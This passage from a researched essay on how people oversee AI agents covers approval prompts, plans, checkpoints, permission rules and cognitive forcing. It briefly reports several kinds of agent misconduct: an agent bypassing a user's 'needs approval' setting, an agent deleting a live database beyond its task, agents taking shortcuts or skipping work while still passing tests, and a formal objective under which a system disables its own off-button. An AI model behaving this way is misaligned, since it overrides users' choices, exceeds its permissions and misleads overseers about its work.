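| Chance that deleting is right | Do nothing | Ask an attentive manager | Ask a manager who approves half of wrong proposals | Delete without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
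| 10% | 0 | −1 | −41.5 | −80 |
| 50% | 0 | 3 | −19.5 | −40 |
| 90% | 0 | 7 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 97% | 0 | 7.7 | 6.35 | 7 |
| 99% | 0 | 7.9 | 7.45 | 9 |

When people approve carelessly, a system should sometimes act without asking and sometimes do nothing. In this illustration, careless approval favours acting when the agent's confidence is between 0.956 and 0.978, but it favours leaving the folder alone over the much wider range from 0.20 to 0.855. An agent that is 50% sure, for example, should neither delete the folder nor show a Confirm button to someone who won't read it.

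With these numbers, asking is never the best option once people approve more than about 78% of wrong proposals. Paid testers in an Anthropic experiment approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw, which would put them past that point.

The case for replacing a person with an automated check depends heavily on how carefully that person reads proposals. Suppose a check takes no time or effort, allows every right action and lets through 17% of wrong ones, the share that auto mode's early version let through in those 52 cases. Asking an attentive manager is still best when the probability that the action is right is between 0.20 and about 0.87. Above that, the check does better because it spares the manager a question. The check does better at every probability than asking the manager who approves half of wrong proposals.

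Horvitz let the values vary with the user's situation. An unwanted interruption does more harm when someone is absorbed in other work, which raises the threshold for acting, while a person in a hurry loses more if the system fails to help. LookOut let users set the values or the two thresholds themselves. A survey of programmers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), suggests that a single threshold would suit many users badly. The autonomy people gave their agents varied much more between programmers than between activities. For instance, 53% gave agents high autonomy in testing and 34% did in planning, and there was no activity on which nearly everyone agreed.

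### Predicting what a person would say

To apply the rule, the system must estimate a probability. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a household robot's software simulates users with different preferences and predicts how each would answer a question. It then estimates how much better the robot could do the task with an answer. A question is worth little if every likely answer would lead the robot to do the same thing.

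If software can predict people's answers well enough, it may not need to ask. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 205 people about which personal data an AI assistant could share in various situations. It then tested a system that predicted each person's answers from their earlier choices and those of similar people. The predictions were right 85.1% of the time. Using only high-confidence predictions raised accuracy to 94.4%, but these covered just 25.9% of requests, so people would still have to answer the rest.

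The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. Wu and colleagues counted only answers that people had marked as "always" or "never", which leaves out any that people didn't want to make permanent. About 69% of the remaining answers were permissions, so a system that always granted permission would have been right about as often. Without a record of a person's earlier choices, the prediction system was right 66.9% of the time. With a full record, though, it wrongly shared data in only about 15% of the cases where people had refused, whereas a system that always granted permission would have done so in all of them.

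Accuracy also varied between people. One participant was generally willing to share data about travel and health but not about finance or shopping, and the system predicted that person's answers correctly only 49% of the time.

When the system predicted a yes, it was right 92.8% of the time. Under the illustrative numbers above, if the charity's agent were that sure about the grants folder, it should still ask, whichever of the two managers was answering. That much confidence might be enough to share someone's taste in music without asking.

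An agent that sees only a user's past approvals also can't easily tell a satisfied user from a tired one. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts how often it checks in with its user. In a test, one simulated user approved 95% of requests. The agent inferred that this user wanted fewer check-ins and stopped seeking approval for low-risk plans, though it still asked about riskier ones. Yet Anthropic takes a similar approval rate as a sign that people have stopped reading. Once an agent asks less often, it has fewer chances to find out which explanation is right.

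As a partial remedy, Wang and colleagues propose that preferences learned from past approvals could fade over time, unlike a permanent "always allow" setting. The agent would then have to start asking again, which might reveal that the person has changed their mind.

### Asking back once

A system can have reason to ask for confirmation even without inferring what the person wants. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) describes a mathematical objective for a system that tries to keep a wide range of possible goals within people's reach. The system doesn't try to learn which of those goals anyone has.

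In one of their examples, a person wants the system to do either A or B but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The system can obey at once or first ask the person to repeat the choice, starting again if the answers conflict. Asking for a repeat catches some mistakes, but it takes time and gives the person another chance to make one. With a 1% discount for each step of delay, the formula gives 0.891 for obeying at once, 0.964 for asking for one repeat and 0.958 for asking for two. The system therefore asks for one repeat and then obeys.

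The example is a simple model, not an experiment with people, and it covers only one reason to confirm. The person already knows whether they want A or B, so the confirmation guards against pressing the wrong button. That wouldn't help a manager who has never looked inside the grants folder. The objective also doesn't always leave people in charge. Heitzig and Potham find that in most cases such a system would disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed.

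### Whose choice it was

Horvitz's rule scores a choice by its benefits and drawbacks, not by who made it. If the agent deletes the grants folder without asking and the manager would have wanted it gone, the deletion scores 10 points. If the agent asks first and the manager considers the question and agrees, it scores only 8. Someone who thinks the manager should decide what happens to the charity's records will find the rule incomplete.

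One response is to add a value for making the choice oneself. If an attentive manager values that at more than the 2-point penalty for a question, asking is better than acting even when the agent is certain. For most of the 600 documents, the manager would presumably put the value near zero. A person also gets that value only by actually making the choice, so a manager who approves whatever appears incurs the penalty with no benefit.

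Defenders of acting on inferred intent can also reply that delegating is a choice. The manager knew what the drive contained, or could have checked, and decided to hand the job over. Making them approve every step would override that decision. This argument is convincing when someone has deliberately set the terms of the delegation, as LookOut's users could by choosing their own thresholds.

The reply is less convincing when delegation is the default. Before August 2026, individual programmers who used auto mode had turned it on themselves. Since then, people on the affected plans who hadn't set a preference have started in auto mode after a notice in the product. They can easily switch it off, but someone who ignores the notice hasn't chosen to delegate in the way the reply assumes.

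Sometimes the person has explicitly chosen to be asked. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June of that year. With Claude set to "Needs approval", Claude sometimes let an automated reviewer approve an action without telling the user, and in one case it created an email draft this way. Although an unsent draft does little harm, and Horvitz's rule might well favour creating it without asking, the user had declined to delegate the approval, which is as much a choice as delegating it would have been.

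## The view that people should decide in advance, through plans, rules and checkpoints

A person can have a say in what an agent does without answering hundreds of questions, by making the important choices before it starts. This view holds that nobody can judge that many small actions well, but most people can judge a plan, set a few standing rules, or review the work at well-chosen points.

Suppose a woman is organising a reunion for forty former classmates. She gives an agent access to her email and bank card, and it proposes to compile a guest list from old emails, find a hall, send invitations, order food and reserve hotel rooms. If she approves that plan, the agent still picks the hall. If she tells it to ask before spending more than £200, it can still choose anything cheaper. If she asks to see the guest list before the agent uses it, the agent decides everything after that.

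### Approving a plan

Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have a plan mode, in which the agent reads the code without changing it, writes a plan for its changes, and waits for the developer to accept or revise the plan. Correcting a misunderstanding is easy at this point because the agent hasn't built anything on it yet. By one count, people turn down 39% of plans, so the step isn't always a formality.

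Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, treat an accepted plan as permission for a bounded proposal, not a guarantee that the plan is good or that the code will match it. They interviewed ten people who work with coding agents, and six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or approving them with little scrutiny. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or inspect the code later. One of them found that reading a skipped section would have saved half an hour.

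Reading a plan carefully doesn't help if the plan leaves out the fact that matters. In one case, an agent's plan relied on a connection that a network restriction made impossible, and the only mention of the restriction was deep in another team's wiki.

Felder and colleagues built a tool, Waypoint, that separates assumptions the agent has evidence for from those it merely asserts. It also shows the options the agent rejected and lets the developer comment on any part of the plan. Sixteen developers planned one new feature for a bookmarking app with Waypoint and another with their agent's ordinary plan mode. With Waypoint, they asked for tests or other evidence 20 times instead of 6, and corrected or added to the software's requirements 15 times instead of 7. But reviewing and revising took an average of 18 minutes instead of 8.

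The developers were also more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan, although they didn't score significantly better on a short quiz about the plan and the code. Their willingness could be reasonable, since someone can judge what a plan will do without knowing the whole codebase. But a well-organised plan may also make people more confident than they should be. Waypoint treats any assumption the developer doesn't reject as accepted, which avoids many confirmations but turns much of the plan into defaults.

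Felder and colleagues then had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans without supervision. The agents followed 31 of the 33 assessable requests that developers had added to Waypoint plans, and 11 of 18 in the ordinary plans. The comparison is rough because the requests differed. In one run of an ordinary plan, the agent passed all the researchers' tests but never built the plan's web and mobile parts, so a developer who looked only at the test results wouldn't have known they were missing.

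Everyday plans can be hard to judge too. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six tasks, such as repaying a credit card and booking a flight. Depending on the group, people could edit the agent's plan, supervise each step, do both, or do neither. Taking part helped them fix flawed plans and mistakes in execution, but in some tasks editing made the plan worse. Taking part also didn't make people better at knowing when to trust the agent, and the researchers suspect that plausible but wrong plans misled them. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. A newer model would write fewer bad plans, though the remaining ones might be harder to spot.

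Even a good plan leaves some choices open. "Send invitations" doesn't specify whether partners are welcome, which could double the size of the hall needed. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a review that an agent does before carrying out a plan. If the agent finds an unresolved choice with important consequences, it asks about it before doing any work that depends on the answer. The organiser can then decide whether to invite partners, provided the agent recognises that the plan leaves this open.

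### When to stop and check

If the organiser checks only the finished reunion, a mistake in the guest list may already have spoiled every later step, but checking each step could be as much work as doing the job herself. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) try to calculate the best compromise.

They first watched eight people supervise agents and found a common pattern. A person confirms whether the result is right. If it isn't, they go back through the steps to diagnose where the first error occurred, tell the agent how to correct it, and have the agent redo the work from there. Seven of the eight disliked being able to confirm only at the end.

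The model of Zhou and colleagues chooses the checks that minimise the expected time this takes. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time from there to the end of the task has three parts:

- the time to confirm the work at step *j*
- if all the work is right, the expected time left from step *j*
- if something is wrong, the time to find the first error and redo the work from there to step *j*, plus the expected time left from the last correct step

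The model weights the second and third parts by their probabilities. With the same times for every step, the formula is:

T(*i*, *j*) = *c* + P × V(*j*) + Σ F(*m*) × [(*m* − *i*)*d* + (*j* − *m* + 1)*r* + V(*m* − 1)]

Here *c* is the time for a confirmation, *d* the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, and *r* the time to redo one step. P is the probability that every step from *i* + 1 to *j* is right. F(*m*) is the probability that the first error is at step *m*, and the sum covers each *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. V(*i*) is the smallest value of T(*i*, *j*) over all *j*, and it is zero once the user has verified the last step. The formula leaves out the time spent explaining corrections because the user has to correct every error regardless of where the checks go.

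The paper's example has five steps, with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Each confirmation, inspection and redone step takes one unit of time. The calculation works backwards from the end. If the user has verified four steps, only the fifth can go wrong:

V(4) = 1 + 0.85 × 0 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4))

V(4) is on both sides because a failed fifth step leaves the user with four verified steps again. Solving the equation gives 1.53. The same method gives the other values.

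| Steps already verified | Best next check | Expected time left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | After step 5 | 1.53 |
| 3 | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| 2 | After step 5 | 3.22 |
| 1 | After step 3 | 5.48 |
| 0 | After step 2 | 7.51 |

At the start, the first two steps have a 49% chance of both being right. There is a 30% chance that the first error is at step 1 and a 21% chance that it is at step 2. If the user checks after step 2, then:

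V(0) = 1 + 0.49 × 3.22 + 0.30 × (3 + V(0)) + 0.21 × (3 + 5.48)

A first check after step 2 takes 7.51 units on average, compared with 7.77 for a first check after step 1 and 8.00 for one after step 3. If the first two steps are right, the user should let the agent finish and check again at the end. Checking every step would take 8.96 units, and checking only at the end would take 9.68.

If these were the five steps of the reunion, the organiser would check the guest list and the hall, then see nothing until the agent had sent the invitations, ordered the food and reserved the rooms. The model assumes that the invitations have a 10% chance of being wrong and would take one unit of time to redo, but sending forty people the wrong date would cause her more trouble than that. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding factors such as money and risk in future versions, and requiring checks before high-stakes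 actions.

### What the checkpoint experiment measured

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. They supervised each kind of task once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end.

Intermediate checks reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 seconds to 228.86, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, they made the task 4.5% slower, because the user had stopped to approve work that was fine.

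The saving might be smaller in ordinary use. Every pair of trials in the comparison contained an error, but at the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have none, and an extra check in those runs would only take time. Some real runs have several errors, though, which would make early checks more useful.

The model assumes that each step is either right or wrong and that the user can tell which. If the organiser misses a wrong name on the guest list, the list counts as verified, and she will later look for the problem in the wrong place. The formula also gives a corrected step the same chance of failing again, unless someone updates the probabilities.

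A bigger limitation is that many choices don't have a right answer. The agent may have found a hall that is large enough, affordable and available on the day, but the organiser would rather hold the reunion in their old school. She wouldn't find an error if she checked the agent's work, yet she wouldn't have chosen the hall herself. A checkpoint lets her choose only if it comes before the booking and shows her alternatives.

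The model provides no basis for such a checkpoint, because it is based only on time and, like Horvitz's rule, does not account for who made the choice. It also places fewer checks as agents become more reliable. In a simulation with 16 steps, it placed checks at nearly every step when each step had a 70% chance of success, and a single check at the end when each step had a 99% chance.

### Rules for a simulated day

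A standing rule can settle a choice without a checkpoint. Software can enforce some rules exactly, for example by checking that every file an agent opens is in the one folder it may read. Of the 21 agent products that Wang and colleagues examined, 14 let people write rules and 16 let them set limits, such as which folders an agent can reach. However, people often write their rules as plain-language instructions, which work only if the agent interprets and follows them correctly.

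Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people's own rules protect them. In the study, 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and travel planning. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the person had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

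One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an automated action check allowed eight necessary actions and referred the other ten, including all the overreach, to the person. The third group set four rules before the day began, on spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each, they chose whether the agent should act automatically, ask first or never act.

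| | Approved each action | Automated check | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on rules and prompts | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People with their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). The difference from the automated check was less certain and was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the rules group, which weakens the randomisation, but the result was similar without them.

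The main reason is that most of the rules left the decision for later. People chose "ask first" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the agent asked them about most of the overreach, and they approved two-thirds of what it asked about. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 at the time, and rules allowed the other 15 automatically.

The broad categories partly explain why people chose "ask first" instead of allowing or forbidding actions outright. The deletion category covered both removing a duplicate itinerary, which the person had asked for, and permanently deleting an old timesheet, which they hadn't. A rule that always allowed or always blocked deletion would have treated the two alike. People also had to set the rules without knowing what the agent would try to do, which made "ask first" a sensible answer.

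But many people also chose "ask first" where "never" would have worked. None of the tasks required private information, yet only 10 of the 35 people told the agent never to access it. If all 35 had done so, and everything else had stayed the same, the group would have blocked about 54% of the overreach, roughly as much as people with the automated check.

It is harder to explain why people approved more overreach when they had chosen to be asked. Those who objected most could choose "never", so the people who still received prompts may have been more permissive. That can't be the whole explanation, because the group blocked less overreach even when automatic refusals are included. Approval fatigue doesn't fit well either, since people who saw all 18 prompts approved the least overreach. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already been careful, but they weren't asked for their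 reasons.

Some of these approvals may have been good decisions. In the group that approved each action, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm their flight. This counts as overreach because nobody had asked for the call, but many of those 30 may have been glad of the offer. So a low blocking rate doesn't prove that people lost control. Still, the rules didn't bring the results any closer to what people had said beforehand that they wanted.

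The study is therefore better evidence about what happens when people avoid making rules than about rules that settle decisions. It covered one imaginary day, with no real money or messages, and people might learn which rules they need with longer use.

### A rule written last month

Suppose Tom was helping the organiser with the reunion last month, and she told her agent to share anything about it with him. They have since fallen out, and today the agent sends him the guest list with everyone's phone numbers. The agent has followed her rule, but she would not choose to send him the list now.

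One reply is that rules can be narrow, temporary and revocable. She could have let the agent share only messages about the hall, and only until it had booked one, and she could have cancelled the permission when they fell out. These are good precautions, but she has to think of them and remember that the rule exists.

Current products don't make it easy to decide in advance what an agent may do. Wang and colleagues found that permissions accumulate as people choose "always allow", and that only two of the 21 products they examined had any way to reduce them. They connect this to a July 2025 incident in which an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database. The agent's settings had given it more access than its task needed.

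An old rule can also be better than today's choice. The organiser may have set the £200 limit because she knows she agrees to things when tired. In Yan's study, people sometimes said beforehand that an agent should never do something, then chose "ask first" as their rule. When the agent later proposed such an action, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases, all within a session of about eleven minutes. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or given in. A system could allow for both by letting people cancel a rule whenever they like, but not from the prompt to approve an action that breaks it.

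Narrower rules would help with much of this, but few people will want to write dozens of them. Yan suggests that the system could propose rules based on patterns in what people approve. After the organiser has approved several small food orders, for example, it might offer to approve all orders under £100 automatically. That would save her some work, but she would again be confirming the system's proposal. If she would have accepted a limit of £300 just as readily, the system has chosen the limit for her, and that limit will apply to every order until she changes it.

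## The view that systems should be redesigned around human judgment

The fourth view is that developers should first ask what people need in order to judge well, including attention, practice and time to form an opinion, and then build systems that protect those things. On this view, plans, rules and checkpoints are the wrong starting point because they still leave a person judging work that a system has prepared.

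Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi make this case in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities needed to oversee it. Someone who supervises an agent all day skims a lot of text, approves most of it and does little of the work themselves. When the agent makes a serious mistake, that person may be too tired to notice it and too out of practice to fix it.

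### The irony of automation

The argument is much older than AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants where automatic controls handled normal operation and a human operator took over when something went wrong. Engineers automated what they could because they thought operators were unreliable, then left operators the tasks nobody knew how to automate.

Operators of automated plants got less practice but needed more skill than before, because a plant is usually behaving strangely when a person has to take over. They also lacked a feel for the plant's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get this feel.

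Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installs software because it decides better than the operator, the operator is also badly placed to check its decisions.

A clerk who spent ten years assessing loans by hand can probably still tell when a credit score looks wrong, but one hired after the software arrived may never learn to. Bainbridge had the same worry about industrial plants, which were relying on former manual operators whose skills later generations wouldn't have.

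### How careless approval could train the system

Unlike the controls in a 1983 plant, AI models often learn from their users. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could result. A tired person approves a plan because it reads well. The developer counts the approval as a success and uses it in training, which favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next person reads even less carefully, and their approvals go into training too.

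This can happen without anyone intending it. Studies support parts of the loop; in some, people preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily. But Mitchell and colleagues call the loop potential and don't report a case in which all of it occurred. They recommend that developers check whether the work people approved turned out to be right, which could break the loop.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while keeping track of a whole plan. This difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder.

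### Four things an overseer needs

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, lists four requirements for effective oversight: the overseer must know what the system can and can't do, observe its actions, control its behaviour, and intervene in time when it fails. The bank's clerk would need to know that the score handles irregular income badly and see which missed payments lowered the plumber's score. The clerk would also need a way to recalculate the score without the months in hospital, and to stop the refusal before the letter goes out.

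Passi and Singh find that developers concentrate on intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent did. But being able to stop a system doesn't help people much if they can't tell when to stop it.

In one observed case, a biology laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it picked one fly and treated it as representative of the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic test. A researcher discovered the shortcut only by going back through the agent's steps, and recognised it only because he knew how to do the analysis himself.

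People can control an agent by giving it more detailed instructions. In a small experiment by the laboratory, the agent did slightly better with detailed instructions but cost more to run. Someone who has to spell out the whole method has also done much of the work they wanted to delegate.

### The plumber's loan, redesigned

In the original version, the clerk opened the plumber's file and saw a low score, the word "Refuse" and a signature box. A bank that followed this view would change the order of events.

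1. The clerk sees the plumber's request and bank statements, but no score. They record a provisional answer and a reason, such as "probably lend, but ask about the gap in payments". "Not sure" is also an acceptable answer.
2. The software lists the options: refuse, lend €5,000 or lend the full €9,000. It doesn't recommend one. The clerk picks an option and asks for the evidence for and against it. The missed payments count against lending €9,000, and next year's signed contract counts in favour.
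3. Before signing a refusal, the clerk has to write down what would change their mind. If the answer is "a good reason for the missed payments", the clerk has a reason to phone the plumber.
4. After an hour or two, the clerk moves to other work and a colleague takes over. Each of them also assesses some loans without the software, to stay in practice.

The first step is a form of cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they can accept a suggestion. It addresses people's tendency to start from the first answer they see. Advice can also make people too willing to answer when they are unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had a financial incentive to be accurate.

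The second step is evaluative AI, which Tim Miller proposed in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023). The system may filter out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but the person decides which to explore and when. A clerk is therefore not given a proposal they might approve too readily. The software still influences the decision, though, because it selects the options and the evidence. If it never suggests a smaller loan, the clerk may not think of one.

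Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors to see whether people catch them. The bank could occasionally give the clerk an invented applicant with an obviously wrong score. This would apply the counterfactual test at work. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a system's failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. A few invented files a month might avoid that problem, but would reveal less about any one clerk.

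### Do these designs help people catch mistakes?

The best early evidence comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI offered suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. In the ordinary designs, the suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation. In the forcing designs, people had to make their own choice before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

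When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. The share of correct answers rose from 8% to 27%, a large improvement, but people without any AI got 49% of the same questions right. The forcing designs did about as well as each other, so the experiment gives no particular reason to ask for someone's own answer instead of making them wait.

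People found the forcing designs more complex. On average they liked them only slightly less, and that difference could be due to chance. But people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust it less. A company that chooses designs by customer satisfaction might therefore drop the ones that help people when the AI is wrong.

Later results are less encouraging. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The designs failed particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

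In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on AI-written plans, which are closer to what agents produce. They had 214 people review plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some first had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither.

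Ghosh and colleagues found that people who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than people who considered changes, but no group did significantly better than people with no extra questions. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, those who looked for assumptions had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback that people with no extra questions had. Before the adjustment, they were the most accurate group, so it would be unwise to build a product on either result. People rated answering both sets of questions as the most helpful, although it didn't make them significantly better at finding errors.

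There is also little evidence on asking people for their own judgement first. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) describes a study in which radiologists who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI and found it less helpful. This suggests they kept more of their own judgement, but disagreeing more is an improvement only if the AI was wrong.

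### Two tests of evaluative AI

One test clearly favours evaluative AI. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who saw evidence without a recommendation made better decisions than people who got one, and they relied less on wrong advice and took about as long.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, then ran a test that included people who had no AI. In the test, 375 people in Germany read 20 facts about each of four individuals and estimated the probability that each individual earned more than the median income. Kornowicz graded the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 if the individual earned more, 0 if not). An estimate of 80% for someone who did earn more scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

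| Help given | Average Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI (evidence on request) | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in accuracy weren't statistically significant, so evaluative AI may not have been the worst. But there was no sign that it helped, and estimates took about ten seconds longer with it than with no AI. Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative AI group opened the evidence every time.

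When Kornowicz asked people how they had decided, those without AI mentioned roughly three facts about the individuals, while those with evaluative AI mentioned 1.6. The design was meant to make people think about the case, but it may have led them to rely on the software for some of that thinking.

The experiment with the favourable result used the simpler task, guessing house prices from six facts, and showed some evidence automatically. Neither experiment gave people information that the AI lacked. This is an important limitation, because the main reason to ask the bank's clerk is that the clerk can find out about the hospital.

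### Do people lose their skills?

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, randomly gave some people an AI assistant while they solved fraction problems, then removed it without warning. On the final three problems, those who had used the AI got 57% right, while those who had worked alone got 74%. The rules for excluding people might have left more participants who were weak at maths in the AI group, so the researchers fixed this in a second experiment with 667 people. The gap shrank, with the AI group getting 71% right and the other group 77%.

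How people used the assistant may matter. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked for answers got 65% right afterwards, while those who asked for hints or clarification got 76%, about the same as people without AI. Because people chose how to use the assistant, the difference might reflect their motivation. The result still fits the idea that a system should help people reason instead of giving them a conclusion. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment on recommending exercises that also fits this idea. People did better on their own after explanations that compared the AI's choice with an alternative than after explanations of the AI's choice alone.

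These experiments measured performance minutes after a short session. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* points out that this doesn't establish a lasting loss of skill. People who let an AI solve fractions for ten minutes have missed some practice, but they haven't necessarily forgotten what they knew.

Better evidence about experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel and AI can highlight possible ones on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion* reviews a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of patients examined without AI. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

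A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after using AI. Experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after. That difference could easily be chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. The less experienced doctors didn't lose skill either, though their higher detection rate with AI didn't clearly last after the AI was removed.

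Skill loss therefore seems possible, but using AI doesn't automatically cause it. Mitchell and colleagues' claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" is too strong as a general rule.

### When thinking for oneself makes things worse

When a system is better than the person using it, practising without it leads to more mistakes. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial in which doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients with AI and 46.6% without it. If a hospital with similar results had its doctors do one procedure in ten without AI, they would miss adenomas in about 12 more patients per thousand. Even if this practice prevented the entire six-point drop in detection without AI seen in Poland, the AI would have to be unavailable for about a fifth of procedures before the practice prevented as many misses as it caused.

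That estimate combines results from different countries, and the experienced doctors in Norway found no more growths with AI than without it. A doctor's skill may also matter while the AI is running. But there are safer ways to practise. Bainbridge suggested simulators where hands-on control during a shift wasn't practical, and a bank could have its clerks assess old loan files with known outcomes.

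Cognitive forcing has a similar cost. Across all questions in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people identified the right ingredient to remove 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, those averages imply the following accuracy when it was right:

- Ordinary designs: (56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72%
- Forcing designs: (57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 = 67%

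Forcing raised accuracy by about 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. If those differences stayed the same, forcing would improve results only with a system that was wrong more than about 21% of the time. With one that was wrong 5% of the time, it would lower accuracy by nearly 4 points. This is a rough calculation from rounded averages, and it treats all mistakes as equally serious, whereas a bank might accept a few more ordinary errors to avoid refusing someone because they were in hospital.

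Asking the clerk for a provisional answer on every file also adds work, which could make performance worse. Bainbridge mentions a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer too. Asking for a provisional answer makes more sense for files where the clerk can find information the software lacks, or where a mistake would be especially harmful.

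### Showing that oversight works before relying on it

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, reached a stronger conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and argued that people generally can't do the oversight these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make flawed software look safe. Green proposed that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any planned human oversight will work. The public would review that case before the agency could use the algorithm.

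If the same rule applied to the plumber's bank, the bank would have to test its clerks before they refused any real applicant. It could give them old files, some with wrong scores, and compare their decisions with those made by the software alone and by clerks working without it. This goes further than the EDPS's advice to presume that a system is deciding when staff rely on it heavily, because the bank would need evidence in advance.

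The disappointing experiments make Green's demand more persuasive. Asking for a provisional answer and listing evidence on each side sound sensible, and a bank could easily adopt them without discovering that they made no difference. But a test before launch can't show how clerks will behave after two years, so the bank would have to keep testing, perhaps with invented applicants.

The demand could also delay software that would treat people better than the current process. Clerks working alone make mistakes too, and nobody requires a bank to prove that their judgement works before they refuse a loan. A fair test would compare the new arrangement with the existing one, not with perfect oversight. If the clerks added nothing, the bank might still be able to justify using the software, but it couldn't cite their signatures as the reason to trust it.

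## Whether people who approve are deciding

People who are really deciding should refuse bad proposals much more often than good ones. Researchers have checked whether software testers, doctors, child-welfare workers and others do this. Some groups barely distinguished good proposals from bad, while others did so fairly well.

### One dangerous command

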